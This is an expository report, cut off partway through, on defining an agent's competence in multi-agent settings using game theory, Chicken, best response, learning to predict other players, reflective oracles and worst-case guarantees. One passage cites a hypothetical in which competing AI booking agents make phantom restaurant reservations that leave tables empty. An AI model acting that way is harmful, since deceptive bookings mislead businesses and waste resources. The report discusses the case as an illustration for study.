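# Defining competence when several agents interact

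## What competence means for one agent, and what a second agent changes

In game theory and decision theory, an agent's competence is how well it achieves its own aims, whatever they are. An agent can be anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. For a single agent in an environment that follows fixed rules, theorists can define competence reasonably well as the success the agent can expect. This definition works less well when the environment contains other agents, who make their own choices and respond to what they see, because the same behaviour can then be excellent or ruinous depending on who the others are. Theorists have proposed several formal definitions for this case, but these conflict even on very small examples, and none is generally accepted.

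### Aims and competence

An agent can be competent whether or not its aims are good. A burglar who opens a safe in two minutes is a competent burglar. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, makes a similar distinction for machines that act on behalf of people. It separates alignment, the match between a machine's preferences and those of the person it serves, from capabilities, which correspond to competence and describe how well the machine satisfies its own preferences. A self-driving car that takes the motorway although its passenger wanted the beach road may have driven perfectly by its own objective, so its fault is one of alignment, whereas a car that miscalculates which route is better has a fault of capability. The paper requires that any degree of alignment can go with any degree of capability.

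*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader sense of competence. It sets out a framework for a robot to assess its own competence, and one of the five factors is how well the robot's objective matches what the user intended. Including that factor makes sense for an engineer deciding whether to trust a delivery robot. But it makes the word useless for asking how good an agent is at achieving its own objective, so this report uses the narrower sense. A footnote in the paper limits the framework to a single agent.

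Once the aims are given, decision theory needs two things to grade a choice. One is a *payoff*, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own aims. The other is a probability for everything that might happen after each action. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, write the expected payoff of an action x as

E[U | x] = Σ_y Q(y | x) · U(x, y)

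U(x, y) is the payoff of doing x and then observing y, and Q(y | x) is the probability of observing y after doing x. The expected payoff of x is the sum, over all y, of each payoff multiplied by its probability. The best action has the highest expected payoff, and an agent does well to the extent that its choices come close to that maximum. A farmer choosing a crop for the local climate can estimate Q from old weather records, and the weather does not depend on what the farmer plants.

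### Legg and Hutter's measure

A score for one decision does not measure an agent's overall competence, because an agent may do well in one environment and badly in another. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a single number that covers all environments. They call this number intelligence, but their informal definition is very close to competence as used here: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

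In their set-up the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and so on without end. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of the exchange. The environment is likewise a rule, one that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history. No environment may pay out more than 1 in total reward. The score of an agent π is then

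Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and represents the ability to achieve goals. The sum covers the "wide range" by including every such environment that a computer program can describe. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Because there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have equal weight, so Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor. Each additional bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of less than a millionth.

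The sum gives every agent a single number between 0 and 1, so the formula ranks them. Legg and Hutter work out part of the ranking by argument. An agent that acts at random comes out near the bottom because it misses even the simplest regularities. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays superbly but also scores very low, because chess carries a small weight and the machine can do nothing else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue. The same learner with a longer memory does better still, since it can discover, for instance, that an environment rewards alternating between two actions.

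The score also separates competence from luck, because it counts expected reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each and asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note whenever the player answers yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers yes without thinking, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A dim player who never saw the pattern might answer no and live. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

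The measure has well-known weaknesses. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection has some force, because K depends on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Changing the language shifts K by only a limited number of bits, but K is an exponent in the weights, so a shift of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. The ranking of agents therefore depends partly on convention. Still, once the convention is fixed, every agent has a score, whereas no generally accepted measure provides one for agents that interact.

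The chess example already contains the difficulty. The rules of chess do not determine which move comes next; an opponent does. "Chess" is therefore a whole family of environments in the formula's sense, one for every way an opponent might play, and Deep Blue's expected reward differs from one to another. The formula copes by treating each opponent as one more fixed rule, and by weighting it according to the length of its program. An opponent who plays the first legal move on the list thus counts for far more than a grandmaster whose play takes a long program to describe. Nobody who wanted to know how good a chess player is would choose those weights. (Later work replaces them with an average over line-ups of other agents, as in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014).)

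### Chicken

A much smaller game than chess can show what goes wrong. Two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road. Each can yield by swerving or dare by driving straight. In each cell of the table, the first payoff belongs to the driver who picks the row.

| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver most wants to dare while the other yields. The second-best outcome is that both yield, the third is yielding alone, and the worst is the crash when both dare.

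Suppose Column yields with probability p. If Row dares, it earns 4 when Column yields and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 4p. If Row yields, it earns 3 when Column yields and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. The two are equal at p = 1/2. If Column yields nine times in ten, daring is worth 3.6 and yielding 2.8. If Column yields one time in ten, daring is worth 0.4 and yielding 1.2. Row's better choice depends on how often Column yields, even though Row, the road and the payoffs are the same in both cases.

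In game theory, a *strategy* is a full rule for what an agent does in every situation it may meet, and it may include chance moves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that a player may have to choose more than once, and that a strategy covers every choice. In a single round of Chicken, the only strategies are to yield, to dare, or to choose between the two at random with some probability. Over two rounds, a driver needs a first move and a reply to each of the four ways the first round can end, which gives 32 strategies even without chance moves. Over three rounds, there are more than two million.

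A *best response* is a strategy that earns the highest payoff against given strategies of the other agents. In Chicken, the best response to yielding is to dare, and the best response to daring is to yield. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing alone. Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver always dares and the other always yields. In the third, each driver yields with probability 1/2. Against a driver who does this, the other earns 2 on average from either move, so yielding with probability 1/2 is also a best response. Each of the four outcomes then occurs a quarter of the time, and each driver's expected payoff is (3 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2.

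Both drivers would do better than in that last equilibrium if both yielded, since each would earn 3. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Every cell except the crash is Pareto efficient. A sharper comparison needs *joint welfare*, one number that sums up how well all the agents do. Sourbut and colleagues use the average payoff, which is 3 if both yield, 2.5 if exactly one does, and 0 in a crash. Mutual yielding is therefore the best joint outcome, but it is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain 1 by daring while the other yields.

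Joint welfare depends on how the agents' payoffs are scaled relative to each other, a weakness that is absent when each agent's payoffs are considered separately. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten does not change what that agent prefers. If only Row's payoffs are multiplied, no best response changes and the three equilibria stay the same. But the average payoff for mutual yielding becomes 16.5, and the average when Row dares and Column yields becomes 20.5, so the second outcome is now the best one for the pair. A definition of competence that includes joint welfare therefore first needs a way to compare one agent's payoffs with another's.

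The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* sorts games into three kinds by how far the agents' interests clash. In a *zero-sum game*, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In a *common-interest game*, all agents have the same payoffs, as when several robots move stock around one warehouse for one owner. Everything in between is a *mixed-motive game*, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. Chicken is an example, because the drivers agree that a crash would be terrible but disagree about who should swerve. Mixed-motive games are the awkward case, and the Foundation puts nearly all dealings between people in this class.

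### What a definition has to settle

Ortega and colleagues explain that when the environment is itself an agent, the decision-maker no longer has the part of the expected-payoff formula they call Q, the probabilities of what follows each action. It has only some knowledge of what the other agent wants. Game theorists replace Q with an assumption about how the other agent will behave. Ortega and colleagues work through two extreme assumptions for a decision-maker that moves first. If the other agent is an enemy, the decision-maker replaces the average over replies with the worst reply, and if it is a friend, with the best. In Chicken, Row should therefore yield under the enemy assumption (guaranteeing 1 rather than 0) and dare under the friend assumption (getting 4 rather than 3).

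Column has its own payoffs and isn't simply a friend or an enemy, so p is usually taken from a Nash equilibrium. But Chicken has three equilibria. In one, p is 1 and Row should dare. In another, p is 0 and Row should yield. In the third, which is mixed, p is 1/2 and Row does equally well either way. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, but some games have several, and then the missing probabilities must still come from outside the game.

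A definition of competence among several agents has to specify whom the agent plays against. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) focus on this problem in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, their survey of agents that learn while other agents learn too. They found that researchers were pursuing different goals without stating which, so nobody could compare the results, and they asked what standard the field was using. Of the five goals they identify, the nearest to competence is to design an agent that earns a high reward for itself. They consider a strategy effective if it does well in an environment with a chosen class of opponents, and whoever chooses the class has to defend that choice.

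Shoham and his co-authors illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. The only equilibrium is to play each throw a third of the time, and a player who does so breaks even on average against anybody. Yet 495 people entered the 2005 championship in Toronto, and the winner claimed to have read his opponents' minds. One winner proves very little, and Shoham and his co-authors admit that the example is partly a joke. But a strategy that breaks even against everyone also breaks even against the weak players, whom others in the field will be beating. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) makes a related point about tests of AI systems, where an agent may cooperate with one counterpart and exploit another, and where small changes in roles, private information or power can alter what competence means.

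A definition also has to specify whether an agent gets credit for changing how the others behave. Shoham and colleagues show why with a second small game, in which Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. Row always scores one more with Down than with Up (2 instead of 1 if Column plays Left, and 4 instead of 3 if Column plays Right). Column prefers Left when Row plays Down and Right when Row plays Up. If Row keeps playing Down, Column learns to play Left, and Row collects 2 each round. If Row keeps playing Up, Column learns to play Right, and Row collects 3. Grading each move separately would count Up as a mistake every time, even though Row ends up with 50% more by playing it. Shoham and colleagues conclude that one cannot separate learning from teaching in such a setting.

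Legg and Hutter's formula can handle part of this. Its environments react to the whole history of play, so one of them can include a Column that learns, and a Row that teaches it well gets a higher score. The formula leaves out the case where others adopt a different rule because of who the agent is. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, make this objection to much of AI research and cite Legg and Hutter among their examples. They argue that people, institutions and other programs observe a system once it is in use and adapt to it, so the probabilities the system faces come to depend on the system itself. In Chicken, a driver with a reputation for never swerving faces a different p from a driver with a reputation for caution. Definitions of competence differ on whether such a reputation is a skill or a circumstance, and therefore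 on whether the power to bind oneself in advance is part of competence.

A remaining question is how much of a joint result belongs to one agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) describes the subject as the study of outcomes that perhaps none of the players intended, and Trivedi and colleagues imagine such an outcome. Three competing AI systems that reserve restaurant tables in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though every system has carried out its objective flawlessly. The paper infers that good performance, among agents that adapt to one another, is a property of the whole coupled system. Taken strictly, this goes too far, because it would rule out defining competence for an individual agent. One agent's expected payoff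 is a definite number once the others' strategies are known, as 4p was for the daring driver.

The agent's share in the joint result is harder to determine. In Chicken, joint welfare is 0 if the drivers crash, 2.5 if only one swerves, and 3 if both swerve. Crediting each driver with what its swerve alone would have added gives 5 units of credit in total for an improvement of 3. Crediting them in sequence gives 2.5 to the first driver counted and 0.5 to the second, although both did the same thing. Averaging over both orders gives each driver 1.5, which looks fair, but that rule has to be chosen because it doesn't follow from the payoffs.

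## Competence as the best response to what the others do

One way to define competence among several agents is to judge each agent only by how well it responds to what the others actually do, not by the joint result. If we hold the others' strategies fixed, they become part of the environment, and the ordinary theory for a single agent applies. An agent is then fully competent if its strategy is a best response to theirs.

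Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, carry out this step for any number of agents who act simultaneously and each see only their own observations and rewards. For a given agent, they treat the other agents' strategies as part of the environment and average over whatever that agent cannot see. The result is what they call the agent's subjective environment, which has a definite probability for every observation and reward after every action. These are the probabilities that Ortega and colleagues found missing. The agent's best response is the optimal strategy in its subjective environment.

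This view has the advantage of requiring neither a comparison between agents' payoffs nor a choice of typical opponents. It also covers opponents who learn, because an agent's strategy includes how the agent reacts to experience. In the game where Row teaches Column to play Right, a patient Row's best response to Column's way of learning is to keep playing Up.

### Grading a response

Few agents respond perfectly, so the definition needs degrees. Leike and colleagues call a strategy an ε-best response if its expected payoff falls short of the best attainable by less than ε, where ε is some small number. The shortfall is in units of payoff, so it grows tenfold if someone multiplies all the payoffs by ten. The share of the attainable range avoids this:

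score = (U − U_min) / (U_max − U_min)

U is the agent's expected payoff. U_max and U_min are the highest and lowest expected payoffs it could have had from any strategy, given what the others do. A best response scores 1 and the worst response scores 0. (Sourbut and colleagues grade individual capability in delegation games along similar lines.)

In Chicken, against a Column that yields nine times in ten, daring (worth 3.6) scores 1, yielding (worth 2.8) scores 0, and tossing a coin between them scores 0.5. The scale can exaggerate small differences. If Column yields 51 times in 100, daring is worth 2.04 and yielding 2.02, yet the scores are still 1 and 0. If Column yields exactly half the time, both moves are worth 2 and the score is 0/0. Adding a terrible option also raises the score of every move except the best. If Row had a third move worth −10, yielding to the Column that yields nine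 times in ten would score 0.94 instead of 0. These are faults of the scale rather than of defining competence as best response, and reporting how far the payoff falls short of the best available alongside the score deals with most of them.

A more serious case arises when Row makes it plain that it will dare whatever happens, and Column yields. Row gets 4 when it could have had 3 by yielding, and Column gets 1 when it could have had 0 by daring. Since each did as well as it could against the other's move, both get a perfect competence score of 1, although Row's payoff is four times Column's.

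A defender of the view accepts this result, on the grounds that Column did the best it could, since the only alternative was a crash, and its low payoff reflects its situation. A farmer who saves everything that can be saved in a drought has not farmed badly. This answer seems right to the extent that Column really had no influence over Row's commitment, just as the farmer has none over the weather.

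But the score describes a single encounter, and the driver may not earn it again in the next one. If the same darer meets another darer, it gets a payoff of 0 when yielding would have given it 1. If the same yielder meets another yielder, it gets 3 when daring would have given it 4. Both then score 0. The darer that met a yielder earned its perfect score without responding to anything, much as the dim player in Legg and Hutter's banknote game survives without noticing the pattern. For the score to measure an ability, the agent has to choose the best response because it foresees what the others will do, while they are trying to foresee what it will do.

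### Learning to predict the other players

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, gave an encouraging answer for games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with a belief that assigns a probability to each full strategy the others might be using. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule as it watches them play, and always follows the strategy with the highest expected payoff under its current belief.

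The result needs one condition, the *grain of truth*. Each player's initial belief must give some weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis gains weight whenever it gave the observed move a higher probability than the player's overall forecast did. No other hypothesis can outpredict the true one forever, so the player's forecast of future play approaches the truth with probability one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on the total prediction loss that is proportional to log(1/w), where w is the initial weight of the true hypothesis. Cutting w from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound.

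A player that best responds to a nearly correct forecast is also nearly best responding to the others' real strategies. When every player does this, their strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is an ε-best response to the rest. So if the condition holds, rational players become competent in the best-response sense just by watching one another.

Leike and colleagues give an example where the condition holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the game repeats, and each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever", with one such strategy for every t. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, its best response is also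 on the list. Both players therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever from some round on.

If we add tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, the best response to the longer list is no longer on it, so the guarantee no longer holds. Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing strategy too leads in a circle. If agent 2 adds agent 1's strategy to its list, agent 2's forecast changes, and so may its best strategy. That new strategy may be missing from agent 1's list, and if agent 1 adds it, agent 1's best strategy may change in turn. The players need a list that already contains the best strategies of players who use that same list. Finding a large list of this kind is the *grain of truth problem*.

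### Two impossibility results

Some beliefs satisfy the condition trivially. If each driver in Chicken is certain from the start which of them will swerve, and they agree, both are right from the first round, but only because they have assumed what they would otherwise have to learn. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, studied more cautious players, who optimise in infinitely repeated games and whose beliefs meet a diversity condition he calls neutrality. In many such games, each player picks a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play.

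*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) illustrates how rational players can fail to predict each other. In matching pennies, players A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails, and A wins if the pennies match while B wins if they differ. Suppose both players care only about the current round. Each believes that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and gives some weight to every possible bias. After a few rounds, a player's estimate almost never makes heads and tails exactly equal in value, so it plays one side for certain. In later rounds it may play the other side for certain. A player who switches like this isn't tossing a coin with a fixed bias, so its opponent's beliefs leave out what it is actually doing, even though they cover every possible bias.

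In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), Nachbar generalised the result by showing that, for a large class of repeated games, no beliefs satisfy certain conditions of learnability, consistency and diversity together. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, explains that, roughly, players with a rich enough set of strategies cannot both predict each other and play best responses to their own beliefs. Someone who wants to defend rational learning can still reject the diversity condition and look for less even-handed beliefs.

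Foster and Young showed that this way out fails for one class of games. They let players hold any beliefs and learn in any way, but made them slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. In their example, A and B play matching pennies every day for snacks. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If the pennies differ, A buys B either a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes these snacks.

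Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails seems due. A predicts tails and so plays tails. But if B is a good predictor, B foresees this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. No pair of certain choices lets both players predict well. At least one of them must therefore intend to randomise, and a strictly rational player randomises only if both actions are worth exactly the same to it. If B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127, say, then B's tastes must satisfy

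0.127 · u(buy cone) + 0.873 · u(eat chips) = 0.127 · u(drink coke) + 0.873 · u(buy shake)

where u is B's payoff from each outcome. Ten days of play allow only finitely many different forecasts, while B's tastes could take any value in a continuous range. The chance that they fit one of those forecasts exactly is zero. So B does not randomise, A does not either by the same argument, and on almost every day somebody predicts badly.

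This simple version assumes players who ignore the future, for whom James Jordan had already found a similar result in 1993. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players with any degree of patience short of caring equally about all future rounds. It has the following assumptions:

- Two players repeat a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both to mix over all their actions, as in matching pennies.
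- Before play starts, chance adds a small random amount to each payoff, and each player sees only its own payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational, and they learn only from the actions they observe.

If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. The standard for prediction is fairly lenient, because a player counts as learning if its mean squared error goes to zero over time, even if it still makes occasional bad forecasts.

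Chicken is not a game of this kind. Two drivers could settle into a pattern where Row dares and Column yields, and each would predict the other perfectly. Foster and Young prove a corollary for every finite game, but they add normally distributed noise to the payoffs and conclude only that failure has some positive probability. Because this noise is unbounded, it can turn any game into something like matching pennies, so we can infer little about Chicken itself from the corollary. They also point out that an outside observer may see average play approach equilibrium frequencies while the players keep predicting badly.

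The theorem is still awkward for the best-response view. When both players of matching pennies choose a side with certainty, the loser has made the worst possible response and scores 0 for that round. One player therefore scores 0 in every round, even though both are perfectly rational. More study doesn't help, because the opponent studies too. The score works well for assessing play afterwards, but in such games two equally matched agents can't both reliably do well on it.

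One option is to require slightly less than perfect rationality. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* considers players who hold a hypothesis about each other, test it often against recent moves and replace it when it fails. Their strategies are only ε-best responses to what they believe. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism, which lets agents hold partial rather than complete models of their surroundings. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein keep the Bayesian players and look for a better list of strategies.

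### Reflective oracles

Their solution uses an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*. In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is a black box that a program can consult for answers it could not work out by itself. A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program T, given input x, prints 1 with probability greater than p. These programs may toss coins. They may also consult the same oracle, so it has to answer questions about programs whose behaviour depends on its answers.

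The definition requires a definite answer only when the true probability is above or below p. When it equals p exactly, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to print 1 or 0, then prints whichever the oracle rates less likely. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle gives each answer with equal probability, the program prints 1 half the time, so the true probability is exactly 1/2 and the random answer is allowed.

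The same trick lets agents predict one another. Suppose an agent has two actions, α and β, and V(α) and V(β) are the best expected payoffs it can get after each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and colleagues build a program that prints 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

This is above 1/2 exactly when α is better. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2 and does α if told yes. The oracle can answer at random only if the two actions are equally good, so randomising never lowers the agent's expected payoff. In Chicken, each driver would ask whether daring is better than yielding. The oracle can consistently answer "yes" to Row and "no" to Column, or the reverse. It can also consistently answer both at random with probability 1/2, because each driver is then indifferent. These are the game's three equilibria.

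The large list contains every environment that a coin-tossing program with access to the oracle can produce. A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over the list, for instance by giving more weight to shorter programs, as Legg and Hutter do. Leike and colleagues prove that the resulting forecast is also on the list, and that a program with the oracle can compute an optimal strategy for any environment on it. The list therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of the same kind, and every such agent has a grain of truth.

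This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. Their result holds for almost all payoffs in a continuous range. There are only countably many programs, with or without an oracle, so a continuous random draw has probability zero of hitting a case on the list.

What the agents achieve depends on how much they know. If they know the game and one another's strategies, they have optimal strategies that together form a Nash equilibrium and remain best responses even after moves that nobody actually makes. If they know the game and know that the others are Bayesian too, but must learn the others' strategies, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem shows that they approach an ε-Nash equilibrium in a repeated game.

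Agents that don't know the game may fail even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues construct two Bayesian players of matching pennies. One repeats α, α, β, and the other always plays α. Each believes that deviating from its routine will very probably bring a payoff of zero forever, so neither experiments. They win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds, although each could win every round against the other's routine. Scoring each player by its share of the attainable range is sensible here, and gives 2/3 and 1/3.

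The remedy is to make the agents explore. In Thompson sampling, an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. If all agents do this over the large list, then for any ε > 0 the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1, even though none of them knew the game. They still don't learn what would have happened after moves they stopped making, so the equilibrium may depend on untested beliefs. The proofs for several agents are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

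No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues give a procedure whose answers eventually settle on those of such an oracle. It answers the first k questions to a limited precision, runs each program for only k steps, checks the answers for consistency and backtracks if they clash. It then repeats this for k + 1, and so on. No observer can tell when the answers have settled. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical, and it is best read as a proof that mutual prediction is coherent, not as a method for building a competent agent.

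### Agents that predict themselves

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses the same solution and adds an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy. Meulemans and colleagues go further in this direction and change what counts as a best response.

A standard Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own strategy as something outside it. Meulemans and colleagues instead give the agent beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which describes the agent's behaviour together with everything else. The change is easiest to see in the forecasts. After a history h, the standard agent gives an observation e that follows action a the probability

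ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

where ν runs over possible environments and w is the agent's current belief in each. The agent that predicts itself uses

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

where λ runs over possible universes. The important difference is the extra a inside w. The agent's own action now counts as evidence about which universe it is in, and hence about what other agents are like. The *embedded best response* is the strategy with the highest expected payoff according to ρ.

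Suppose such an agent plays Chicken once against an exact copy of itself. The copy makes the same choice, so the agent expects 3 from yielding and 0 from daring, and it yields. By the ordinary definition, this is the worst response available, because daring against a driver who yields earns 4 rather than 3. The agent therefore scores 0 when competence is measured as a share of the attainable range, even though Meulemans and colleagues would call its play optimal. Their own example is the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where the standard agent defects and theirs may cooperate.

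The disagreement comes from an old dispute in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and an agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential theory because it gives agents new ways to reach cooperation, and because it fits the way current AI models predict actions and observations together. Cooperation is a reason to like the outcome, but a causal theorist need not accept it as a reason to adopt the theory. Still, when an agent faces an exact copy in the same position, one can't dare while the other yields, so it seems strange to criticise the agent for missing a payoff of 4 that it could never have had.

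Most other agents are only somewhat similar to the one choosing, so its best response depends on how likely they are to act as it does. Suppose Row thinks there is a probability s that Column will do whatever Row does, and that otherwise Column yields nine times in ten. Yielding then has an expected payoff of 2.8 + 0.2s and daring has one of 3.6 − 3.6s, so yielding is better once s exceeds about 21%. Two agents with the same payoffs and the same opponent can thus have different best responses because they hold different beliefs about how similar they are to that opponent. Meulemans and colleagues show that a belief that favours shorter programs always includes some link between an agent's own actions and those of others, since a universe with similar agents takes less code to describe. It is much harder to determine how strong that link should be.

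Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's beliefs give some weight to the true universe (a "grain of truth"), its predictions of its own actions and observations converge to the truth with probability one. They also prove that such agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is nearly a best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with the others'. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Under further conditions, the agents approach an *embedded equilibrium*, which uses the true similarities between the agents. To secure the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective oracle to universes, and they prove that an alternative device, the reflective universal inductor, also exists.

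### Equilibrium is a property of the group

All these convergence results lead to some form of equilibrium, but defining competence as playing an equilibrium strategy is a problem because equilibrium is a property of a set of strategies, one for each agent. We can't tell from one agent's strategy alone whether it is part of an equilibrium. In Chicken, always yielding is part of an equilibrium if the other driver always dares, but not if the other driver always yields.

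An equilibrium strategy also need not be a good choice against the actual opponent. If Row yields half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, and Column yields nine times in ten, Row earns 3.2 when it could have earned 3.6. Its payoff is only halfway between the worst and best it could get against this Column. The equilibrium would justify Row's strategy only if Column also played its equilibrium strategy.

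When a game has several equilibria, rational agents who all want to play an equilibrium may still fail to reach one. In Chicken, Row can play its part in the equilibrium where Row dares while Column plays its part in the one where Column dares, so both dare and they crash. Repetition makes the choice harder, since the folk theorem shows that repeated games typically have a vast number of equilibria.

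Rational learning does not select an equilibrium either. In the prisoner's dilemma example, the players' initial beliefs determine whether they cooperate forever or end up defecting, and both outcomes are equilibria. The reflective oracle avoids a crash in Chicken only because both drivers consult the same one. Row dares under some reflective oracles and Column dares under others, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either kind. Without a shared oracle, a driver has to guess which equilibrium the other driver expects, that is, how likely the other driver is to yield.

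## Competence as a guarantee against any opponent

A driver that can't tell what the other driver expects may still be able to limit how badly it does. Several definitions of competence therefore judge an agent by its worst case over everything the others might do. The agent then needs no beliefs about the others, and so no grain of truth, because the guarantee holds even if they act at random or out of spite. The definitions differ in what the agent has to guarantee.

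### Security value

The plainest thing to guarantee is a payoff. An agent's *security value* is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee whatever the others do:

v = max_s min_o U(s, o)

Here s ranges over the agent's strategies, including randomized ones, o ranges over everything the others might do, and U is the agent's expected payoff. A fully competent agent plays a strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least v.

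*Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) recommends this standard to designers of agents for computer networks. Machines fail, and other agents may not play their part in an equilibrium, but a guaranteed payoff doesn't depend on what the other agents do.

Sometimes the guarantee is even free. In one of Tennenholtz's games, two players each send a message over a fast line or a slow one, and each gets only half the value if they pick the same line. Say that a message is worth 90 alone on the fast line and 72 alone on the slow one. In the mixed equilibrium, each player picks the fast line with probability 2/3 and expects 60. A player that picks it with probability 4/9 also expects 60, but gets it whatever the other player does:

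- If the other picks the fast line: 4/9 × 45 + 5/9 × 72 = 60.
- If the other picks the slow line: 4/9 × 90 + 5/9 × 36 = 60.

Tennenholtz proves that the security value equals an equilibrium payoff in a broad class of games with two players and two moves each, provided that the safest strategy is randomized.

In Chicken, judging competence by the payoff a player can guarantee makes the most timid driver the most competent. If Row yields with probability q, it expects 4 − q against a Column that yields and q against a Column that dares. The worst case is q, which is highest when q = 1, so the security value is 1 and Row can guarantee it only by always yielding. Against a Column that yields nine times in ten, always yielding earns 2.8, while always daring earns 3.6. Such caution makes sense in a zero-sum game, where, by the minimax theorem, the security value is also the equilibrium payoff.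 In Chicken, Row gives up good payoffs to guard against a Column that would rather crash than yield.

Over many rounds, an agent can take more risks and still meet the standard. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making* proves that an agent with n actions can ensure that it earns less than its safety level in at most n − 1 rounds. In Chicken, a driver could dare until the first crash and always yield after that. It would earn 4 in every round before the crash and fall below its safety level of 1 only once. But a driver that always yields also meets the standard, even against a Column that would have yielded every time, so the standard doesn't distinguish between these two drivers.

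### External regret

A better standard would demand more from an agent whose opponent turns out to be soft. *External regret* does this. It measures how much more the best single fixed action would have earned against the moves the others actually made:

R_T = max_a Σ_t U(a, o_t) − Σ_t U(a_t, o_t)

The sums run over rounds 1 to T, a_t is the agent's action in round t, and o_t is the other agents' actions in that round. If Column yields in 90 of 100 rounds, always daring would earn 360 against those moves, while always yielding would earn 280. A driver that always yielded therefore has an external regret of 80.

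On this view, an agent is competent if its average regret per round goes to zero against every possible sequence of the opponent's moves. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach to Adversarial Online Learning* (2016) attributes both the idea and the first method that achieves it to James Hannan. Any such method has to randomise, because an opponent that could predict each of the agent's moves could make each one a mistake.

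The best-known method is *multiplicative weights*, also called Hedge, which *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) credits to Freund and Schapire. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets out the steps using losses instead of payoffs. For Chicken, we can convert each payoff to a loss between 0 and 1 with the formula (4 − payoff)/4.

1. Every action starts with a weight of 1.
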